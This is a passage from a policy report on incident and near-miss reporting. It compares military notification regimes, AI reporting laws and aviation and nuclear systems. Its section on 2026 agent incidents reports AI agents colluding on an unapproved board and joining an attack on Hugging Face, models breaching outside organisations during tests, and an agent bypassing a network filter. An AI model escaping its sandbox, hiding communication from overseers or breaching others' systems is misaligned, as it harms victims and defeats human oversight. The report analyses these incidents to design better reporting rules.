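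The best-known dispute concerns Zapad 2017, a joint exercise by Russia and Belarus. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have obliged them to invite observers under the document. Western officials suspected that the real total, including related exercises elsewhere in Russia, was several times higher, which Russia denied. An exact count depended on which units belonged to the exercise, and the state holding it was best placed to decide.

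Lower limits would help only a little, because a state could hold smaller exercises. A better rule would count together everything a state's forces do near the same border in the same month. The members could not agree on any such reform. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia proposed changes before 2014, but NATO members were not interested. When they became open to changes in the late 2010s, Russia rejected the idea and withdrew its own proposals.

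### Ukraine's request in February 2022

According to an OSCE (2011) booklet, states used the procedure for unusual activities seven times between 1991 and 2008. The first three requests concerned fighting in or around Yugoslavia in 1991 and 1992. Belarus made the fourth in 1999 about NATO's air campaign there, and six of the seven states it asked replied. Georgia and Russia made the last three within three days in May 2008, mostly about drone flights. Both sides answered and attended meetings, but they went to war ten weeks later.

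Ukraine had already tried the procedure in April 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine's border. EU members drew up recommendations for Russia, but Russia never followed them, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*.

On 11 February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its military activity near the border and in occupied Crimea (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine askes Russia to provide clarifications on military activities in regions adjacent*, 2022). Two days later Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had missed the 48-hour deadline (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*). On 14 February Russia formally replied that it was conducting no "extraordinary" activity near Ukraine's borders, so the procedure did not apply and it would not attend any meetings (Interfax, *Russia refused to attend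 OSCE Ukraine meeting due to absence of significant military activity*).

Belarus, by contrast, came to the meeting on 14 February after Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had asked it about a large joint exercise with Russia. But it insisted in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) that attending did not mean accepting that the procedure applied.

A meeting open to all members discussed Ukraine's request on 18 February, a week after it was made, but Russia stayed away. In the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022), the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. That is about 20 times the size at which a single exercise requires notice. Russia's chief negotiator told TASS that the movements were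 planned combat training and needed no notice. The meeting adopted no resolution, and Russia invaded six days later.

The procedure could not stop a government that had decided to attack, because notices are meant to prevent misunderstandings and Russia's neighbours had read the threat correctly. But with a fixed deadline, everyone could see within days that Russia had refused to explain what its army was doing, even if they disagreed about the number of troops. An agreement on AI could use a deadline in the same way, since a missing answer is much easier to prove than a hidden model.

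In February 2023 the Arms Control Association reported that members were still sharing data electronically under the Vienna Document, although many had refused physical inspections since 2020, citing the pandemic.

### Why some notices last

Alberque and colleagues concluded that modest, narrow, clearly defined agreements between two states last longest. The record supports this conclusion, although narrow agreements also last because they require little of the states that sign them, and there is no way to count the wars that launch notices have prevented.

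A notification rule works better when the other side can observe the activity that requires notice. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within moments, so a state that skips a notice will probably be caught. The 1988 rule also covers every launch of the missiles it names, so a state cannot avoid giving notice by staying below a threshold.

Fixed content makes a notice quick to send and hard to argue about. An officer filling in a date and two areas does not need a minister to approve the wording. Fixed content also makes a late or incomplete notice obvious.

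Regular use matters just as much. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up centres in their capitals, staffed by experts and translators. These centres later carried launch notices and most of the two countries' other arms control messages. People at both ends know the line works, so a new message alarms nobody. The United States and China have had a military telephone link since 2008, but except in emergencies a caller must request a call 48 hours ahead. In August 2022 China cut off defence contacts, and for more than a year it accepted only a few senior calls. The Pentagon thinks China treats military talks as a way to reward or punish the United States.

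The Vienna Document's rule on hazardous military incidents was used even less. It asks states to tell their neighbours about accidents and answer questions. More than 20 years after members adopted it, the OSCE had no documented case of a state using it. Governments rarely volunteer information about an embarrassing event through a channel used only for such events.

Blame partly explains this. A launch notice implies no wrongdoing, because both sides test missiles and are entitled to. A state that makes a request under the Vienna Document is describing the other state's behaviour as unusual, and Russia and Belarus spent much of their replies disputing that description. A better rule would require a state to answer whether or not it accepts the description, and specify that answering concedes nothing.

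China's objections show that the framing of an agreement matters. China refused an agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet one, saying it would imply the same kind of hostility. The United States then worked through a forum of Pacific navies, and in 2014 China accepted a code for encounters at sea with many of the same signals. That year it also signed a voluntary memorandum with Washington on announcing major military activities, which did not oblige either side to announce any particular activity.

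Beijing also fears that launch notices would tell American intelligence when and where to look. But it exchanges them with Russia under a 2009 agreement, which covers only launches toward the other country and lets each side leave two a year unreported. This allowance may be worth copying where a state would otherwise refuse to sign. In September 2024 China notified several countries, including the United States, of its first test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific since 1980. Two months later an American official said that Washington wanted a formal agreement (Aliyeva (2024), in *US wants to conclude agreement with China on notification of ICBM launches*), but there was still none by May 2026.

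### Notices for AI

In 2021 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 one. MIRI's proposed treaty on compute would have countries monitor training runs below the banned size, so governments would need to know about those runs beforehand.

Advance notice suits military machines fairly well. If one navy tests a swarm of autonomous boats, another can see them and may wonder whether they are about to attack. A notice could give the area, the dates and a number to call, much as notices about missile tests do.

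Advance notice suits training runs poorly because the other side mostly cannot see them. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but the images may not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could therefore leave out its most important run with little risk of detection, and its rival would have little reason to trust the notices it did receive. Each might then stop sending them, as Russia did under the Hague Code. Notices of training runs would have to come with some way of checking chips on the ground, which missile launch notices do not need.

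Notice of an AI training run would also be less reassuring than notice of a missile test. A rival told that a launch is only a test knows the missile will land in the sea. If China learns that an American company is about to train a much more capable model, it learns that the development it fears is coming, and it may speed up its own work. To calm a rival, a training notice would have to commit the developer to some restraint, such as stopping at a stated warning threshold and running specified tests on the way.

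Large cyber tests are a better place to start. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If a test had strayed into a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials there might have taken it for an attack by the US government. Before a test with internet access, the developer's government could tell the other side the dates, the agents' network addresses and whom to call. Defenders could then compare the traffic they saw with the notice.

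Such a notice could give cover to a real attack. Critics of the India–Pakistan agreement make the same point about its five-day windows, which allow several launches under one notice. The rule would have to state that a notice gives no permission to enter anyone's systems and that defenders may still block whatever they see. Advance notice also could not cover an unplanned escape, which would have to be reported through something like the AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026.

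## Deciding which AI events must be reported as near-misses

A law that requires developers to report unplanned events, such as an agent's escape or the near-theft of a model's weights, has to define those events precisely. If the definition is vague, a developer that wants to keep quiet can argue that nothing reportable happened, and a cautious one may send in so many reports that nobody reads them.

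### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They divide the path to an accident into four stages: hazard, situation, near-miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition in the system that could do harm, and it becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world. They call hazards and situations "issues", and near-misses and harm events "incidents".

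The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies whose definitions the EU tries to follow, divides the stages differently. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event as an incident only if it leads to harm. They put near-misses among the hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The invented payment from the opening section shows the difference:

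| Stage | Example | Wei and Heim | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent will use any password it finds | Issue | Hazard |
| Situation | A customer runs the agent on a network where somebody has left a password in a file | Issue | Hazard |
| Near-miss | The agent begins a transfer and a bank clerk blocks it | Incident | Hazard |
| Harm event | The money is gone | Incident | Incident |

A law requiring reports of "AI incidents" would cover the blocked payment under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. A law requiring reports of "hazards" would cover it, but would also cover every flaw that nobody has yet triggered, and large models have many. Legislators should therefore name near-misses and define them separately.

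Which stage to cover is one of seven choices that Wei and Heim set out for anyone designing a reporting system:

- the goal, which may be to learn from failures or to hold companies to account
- who sends the reports and who receives them
- whether the reports concern safety, rights or security
- how far towards harm an event must have gone
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters give their names openly, in confidence or not at all
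- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking action against it

In the industries studied, mandatory rules generally apply to severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary and free of punishment. For AI red lines, there is a good case for also requiring reports of a narrow set of near-misses, since competing developers have little reason to volunteer embarrassing news. Other near-misses could be reported through a voluntary channel.

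Mandatory reporting has to be narrow because near-misses are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and an estimate that near-misses can outnumber harmful events by 300 to one. If that ratio held for AI, 30 harmful events a year would come with 9,000 near-misses, or 36 every working day. That is one a day for each person in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit as of August.

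Narrow rules need clear wording, though. When American rules on car safety defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that problems concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for those same problems.

### Whether the law requires a report when nobody was harmed

Current laws mostly do not require a report on a near-miss alone.

| Rule | Is a report due without harm? | Deadline after the developer finds out |
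|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | No, except for some breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice (largest general-purpose models) | Not for a near-miss, but perhaps for a serious cyber breach | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cyber breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Only for certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days |
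| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Probably as in California | 72 hours |

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Three of these results require actual harm or disruption, but a company can breach fundamental rights without injuring anyone, for instance with a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity.

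The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act imposes no duty to report mere "incidents". It also requires disruption to infrastructure to be irreversible, as when equipment that nobody can quickly replace is destroyed. If an AI system cut off a city's power for six hours and engineers then restored it, the outage would count only if it also hurt people, breached their rights or did serious damage. The draft describes an early warning system as one purpose of reporting, which fits badly with a definition that requires harm to have occurred. By contrast, the EU's network security law, NIS 2, covers both incidents that have caused severe disruption and those capable of causing it.

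Article 73 applies to high-risk systems such as recruitment software. For the largest general-purpose models, Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadlines. A company that signs the code must meet the deadline for its first report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It must then update the report every four weeks and complete it within 60 days of resolving the incident.

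The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update the model report it gave the AI Office. The office must receive the updated report within five business days of its approval, but the update itself is due only within "a reasonable amount of time", so the office could hear about a near miss months later.

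These duties also apply to near misses with similar models at other companies. That is a good idea, but it works only if those companies publish their near misses.

The code is unclear about whether a company must report the theft of a model's weights within five days if no further harm follows. The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a thief or the model itself takes the weights out of secure storage, and does not mention further harm. But the deadline applies to "serious incidents", and the code gives priority to the AI Act's definition of that term, which requires one of the four results. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating that theft of the weights is enough.

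California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) is easy to misread because it puts its provisions in different codes. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in the Business and Professions Code, while section 1107 of the Labor Code begins a chapter that protects employees who raise concerns. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites section 1107 for a rule that theft of weights counts if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. Under the reporting chapter, as summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

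The reporting chapter also covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The only event that must be reported when no harm has occurred is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests designed to bring it out, and there must be evidence that it materially increases catastrophic risk.

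New York came close to adopting a near-miss rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that it would be amended, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended act as closer to California's law.

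The legislature did keep a shorter deadline and a lower standard of proof. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), developers must report within 72 hours, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, whereas California requires a definite incident. This matters most in the first days, when a developer may know that something went wrong but not how far it went.

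A short deadline is practical only if the first report is short. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria, which would suit a full report weeks later.

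### Testing the criteria on ten cases

Gomez and colleagues, working with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, tried out a set of criteria on real events. They wanted to know which events call for an international response, so an event they set aside might still matter to a national regulator. Assessors take each event through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause it, and how confident is the assessor?
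2. Does existing law exclude it, as it often does for military uses?
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, it escalates immediately, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent events? If so, assessors judge the group together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
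6. Does containing it need cooperation between countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near-miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is necessary).

| Event | Outcome |
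|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of users make sexualised images of real people with Grok | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
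| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues found that the criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and traced the difficult cases to four patterns in current rules.

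Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer cannot observe the harm. A developer may discover that a model helped someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case.

Reporting rules applied to each event separately miss harm that accumulates. Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak. Assessors might rate one image at level 2 or 3 but the whole series at level 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks to group technical failures that share a cause.

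Some legal thresholds are too hard to test events against. A developer's engineers cannot easily tell from their data whether somebody has infringed "obligations under Union law". California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but exclude serious smaller events, such as a breach that affects 10,000 people. The EU's rules for banks use several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

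The last pattern is ongoing harm with no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A reporting rule would be triggered either constantly or never, depending on whether it counted this as an event. Gomez and colleagues proposed monitoring the rate of such cases and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. They acknowledged that this needs agreed categories and far more data than anyone outside the large developers now has.

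The discarded ricin case is the most troubling result for a warning system. The authorities stopped the alleged plot before anyone was poisoned, so it was a near-miss with a potential weapon of mass destruction. But nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and the suspects already knew some toxicology. Assessors therefore discarded the case on the question of cause, before reaching the criterion that sends weapons assistance straight to escalation. Raising an international alarm about AI would be wasteful without evidence that AI played a part, but investigators need time to search a suspect's accounts, and the developers hold the logs. It would be safer to keep such a case open for a fixed period while the authorities ask developers to check, and to discard it if they find nothing.

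A walkthrough like this can prove that the criteria have a gap, since one clear failure is enough, but it cannot show how often they fail. The team chose the cases for variety, not at random, and even in a random sample of ten, criteria that miss one event in ten would catch all ten about 35% of the time. The team also picked events that had already attracted attention, so the walkthrough does not show how many trivial events the criteria would flag.

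The assessors' judgement also affected the results. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok and chatbot cases escalated once the assessors looked at the combined severity, although neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. Another team that followed the scale strictly could have reached a different result. The researchers acknowledged that assessors might disagree, and suggested repeating the exercise with people from several kinds of organisation.

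### The agent incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July and happened during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.

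OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its agents' part by 18 August, and the detailed reports came out on 26 August, 37 days after its finding on 20 July. Counting from the finding, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, the Code of Practice's five-day limit by 25 July, and California's 15-day limit by 4 August. California's limit probably did not apply, because nothing published suggests that the attack killed or injured anyone or did $1 billion in damage. The state's clause on deception might have covered the hidden board, but only if the test was not designed to bring out such behaviour.

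Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before the developer knew that its own agents had carried it out. Any reporting deadline that runs from the developer's awareness therefore started four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. A regulator could shorten that gap by requiring developers to search their logs promptly whenever a victim reports an attack by AI agents.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that one model's code ran on 15 outside systems. The public heard about the earliest test roughly three months after it happened. Under a legal reporting deadline, how late Anthropic was would depend on when it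 noticed the breaches, and a company can delay that date by rarely reviewing its test records. A regulator that sets a deadline should therefore also require regular reviews of those records. Anthropic disclosed a further incident in early September.

The OECD would count both companies' breaches as incidents, since it includes damage to organisations under harm to property. The same breaches may also be near-misses for a red line on cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss, because the agents got into real companies without permission and the losses could have been much larger. A reporting form should therefore have separate questions about actual harm and distance from a red line, so that a developer does not report an event as minor damage and leave out how close it came to the line.

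A smaller event in September is a near-miss on any definition. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the event by 25 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the company's wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If only the sites' own defences kept the agents out, each attempt was also a near-miss.

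### A working test

The Code of Practice's definition of a near miss is too broad for a mandatory report. Whenever a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a serious incident could have happened but did not. A narrower test would require a report within 72 hours once a developer reasonably believes that all of the following are true:

- An AI system acted outside what its operators had authorised, or a person used one in an attempt to cause serious harm.
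- If nothing had stopped the event, it could plausibly have ended in serious harm or a breach of a red line.
- What stopped it was the last safeguard in place, or something that nobody had planned, such as luck or an alert outsider.

Under this test, the refused question is not reportable if the company also has filters and staff who review suspicious accounts. If the model answers, the filter misses it and a member of staff happens to see the conversation, the event is reportable. So is the blocked payment, because only the bank clerk prevented the loss. The condition about the last safeguard limits reports to events where almost no margin remained. It resembles the way American nuclear inspectors count how many steps remained before core damage.

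Some events should be reportable without going through the test:

- Somebody, or the model itself, copies a model's weights without permission.
- An AI system gets into an outsider's computers without permission.
- A model gives substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction.
- A model disables or deceives its monitors, except in a test designed to see whether it will.

This list extends the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues used, and it would include both the Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches. The chatbot questions of 20 September would have to go through the test, since using a public chatbot is not a break-in. They would probably qualify, because the agent had already passed the filter meant to keep it off the internet and could have used the same route for something worse.

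### Testing environments

Developers run dangerous tests on purpose, and a model that attacks a practice network is doing what the evaluators asked. Its score belongs in the capability results, not in a near-miss report. Reporting should depend on whether the agent tried to reach systems that the evaluators were not authorised to use. An agent that tries and fails may have caused a near-miss, and one that succeeds has caused an incident, even if its instructions were to hack.

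A general exemption for testing would be a serious mistake, because the breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all happened during tests. Companies have used similar gaps in American laws on stolen data. Wei and Heim describe research on states that exempted encrypted data from the duty to notify, where companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

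It is also hard to say when a test has only one safeguard left. If agents run in an isolated environment with no monitoring behind it, the environment is the last safeguard, and every failed escape attempt would be reportable. An honest developer could have thousands of these attempts. It should report the first one promptly and then send monthly totals. Having to report them would also give it a reason to add a second safeguard.

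### Repeated small events

A series of events may be serious even if each event is trivial. Suppose agents try to get round a company's last filter 50 times a week, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. They would make 2,600 attempts in a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 93%.

A regulator can have developers group events that share a cause and report a group when its rate rises abnormally. If a group usually has four events a month, random variation alone would produce ten or more in less than 1% of months, so ten is a reasonable trigger. The usual rate should come from the company's early records and stay fixed, since a baseline that rises along with the number of events would hide the increase.

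The company also controls how it groups events, so it could describe one persistent problem as five unrelated ones, much as a state can split a military exercise to stay below a limit on troops. Grouping events by the safeguard that failed would be harder to manipulate than grouping them by motive or model, because a safeguard is a specific piece of software or a named procedure.

### Harm the developer cannot see

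Gomez and colleagues found that for most kinds of event, the developer is almost the only one to see the danger early and has the least reason to report it. Those who could see the harm, such as hospitals, banks and the police, may not know that AI was involved. The list of automatic reports partly solves this problem, since a developer that finds its weights have been copied must report it even if it does not know who has them.

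Outsiders also need a way to report. New York's law provides for reports from the public as well as developers, and the Code of Practice asks companies to tell users and business customers where to report. Few people are likely to report directly to a government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Businesses that sell AI services should therefore have to pass serious complaints on to the regulator and the company that made the model.

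Even this misses some events. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence services and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. Developers who publish their models' weights also cannot report near-misses that happen on other people's computers. For those models, the regulator has to rely on the police, security researchers and companies that host the models for others.

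## Getting people to report near-misses: aviation and nuclear power

People may not report near-misses even when the term is clearly defined. The person who knows most about a near-miss often caused it, and may lose a job or a licence by admitting it. Aviation has dealt with this mainly by protecting people who report, and nuclear power mainly by imposing reporting duties that are hard to evade. Each industry changed its practices after an accident that repeated an earlier near-miss.

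### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. On the way down, the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided the clearance overrode it. The plane hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

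Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance in the same place. They narrowly missed the mountain at night and discovered the mistake only after landing. The pilots reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

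Accounts differ on whether the government also knew. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the information as shared within the company only. Connell (2017), who directed the reporting system that followed, wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces US aviation rules, had received it too. She recalled in an interview for *Safety through confidentiality*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA had said it didn't know what to do with the information. FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* reproduces the investigators' finding that the agency had known about the wider problem of confusing terminology for several years and had not resolved it in time. A reporting system therefore also needs someone to act on the reports.

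### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. In its first six months, the programme received no reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traced part of the distrust of the agency to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions in the air. Pilots and others who had contributed to that study believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

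The FAA then asked NASA, which researches aviation but has no power over pilots, to run the system. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders.

The FAA had offered leniency in both programmes, so the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference. But the FAA had also persuaded the main organisations of pilots, controllers and business operators to recommend the new system to their members. The record does not show how much each change contributed, so a government that wanted to copy the result would be wise to make both.

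### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation may file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days and group reports about the same event. They may phone the reporter for details. NASA then sends the strip back as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also removes anything that could identify a person or an airline, and destroys the original report. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

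If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, but it cannot order anyone to act. Billings reported that in the first quarter NASA sent 130 alerts and received 108 responses, and recipients were taking action on 70 of them. In a later case, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, and the complaints declined after the mirrors were repositioned.

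The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now receives more than 10,000 in most months, and has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued 8,150 alerts in total, or about one alert for every 280 reports. However, Reynard, then the system's director, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that his staff could not define a trivial report, because several that looked trivial could together point to a real problem.

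In 2017 the system had 28 full-time and part-time staff and received 94,302 reports, or about 13 per person every working day. AOPA reported that only about 7% reached the public database after a full analysis. An AI regulator could likewise have experts read every report quickly and study a small share closely.

### What the immunity covers

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anyone. Under transactional immunity, a person who reports an event escapes punishment for it even if the FAA hears about it from someone else.

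Reporters have use immunity except for crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached. Transactional immunity is narrower. Under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
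- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the past five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

A pilot who mishears an altitude and files a report the next day will therefore keep flying, even if the controller complained to the FAA. A pilot who flies low to impress friends can lose their licence, but the FAA has to prove the case without using the pilot's report.

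The original promise in 1976 went further because one report protected everyone involved in the event. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, tried to abolish transactional immunity. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

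The numbers are weaker evidence for his view than they seem. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. In another 40% he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. A compromise that took effect in July 1979 protects only the person who files a report and lets the FAA finish its investigation.

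Pilots kept reporting after the change. Eisenbraun gives a rate of more than 5,000 reports a year before it, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives about 32,000 by the late 1990s. Air traffic grew much more slowly. This supports Reynard's view that a system might succeed without transactional immunity but that use immunity is essential. About 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so many people file for reasons other than their own protection.

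### Mandatory reporting in Europe

The European Union requires reports by law. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers any event that endangers an aircraft or could do so if not dealt with. Pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and certain others must report listed types of event within 72 hours of learning of them, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority, so a report may take six days to reach it. The employer must send the first results of its analysis within 30 days if it finds a safety risk, and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

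The regulation relies on aviation's "just culture" principle. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes that they report, but this does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintended violations that they learn of only through a report. This protection is closer to use immunity than to the American waiver, because an authority that hears of the event from another source may still act. National criminal law still applies, so a pilot deciding whether to report must also consider the risk of prosecution.

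Annex 19 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, requires every member state to have a mandatory reporting system and a voluntary one that does not punish the people who use it. A separate annex on investigations defines a "serious incident" as an incident with a high probability of an accident, and states must investigate these for all but the lightest aircraft. ICAO cannot fine a state that ignores the rules, and a state may formally declare that its own practice differs.

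Reynard thought mandatory systems might produce more reports but shallower ones, because people fill in the form without explaining themselves. Using a voluntary system alongside a mandatory one deals with this fairly well, since the mandatory system establishes that a serious event happened and the voluntary one can help explain it.

### Nuclear plants and their deadlines

US nuclear regulation places the duty on the company that runs the plant. The NRC's deadlines depend on the event:

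| Event at a reactor | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The operator declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| The reactor shuts down automatically, or the licence requires a shutdown | 4 hours |
| A main barrier has seriously deteriorated, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from working | 8 hours |
| Written "licensee event report" on most of these events | 60 days after discovery |

The third row covers near-misses, since it applies even if nobody needed the safety system while it was broken. The NRC publishes the reports with the plant's name and offers no general immunity, though it is more lenient about faults that a plant finds and fixes on its own. It can be this strict because plants keep detailed logs and NRC inspectors work at every site, so a company could hardly hide a sudden shutdown.

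Nuclear power had a case similar to TWA's. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by a water-level reading, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to warn the other plants that used its design. The company had sent no warning by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, made the same mistake and part of the core melted. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons among them.

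### Measuring how close an event came

Since 1979 the NRC has also run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor's core. When something has gone wrong, analysts estimate the conditional probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For a fault that lay undiscovered, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event that reaches one in a million on either measure is a precursor, and one that reaches one in a thousand is a significant precursor.

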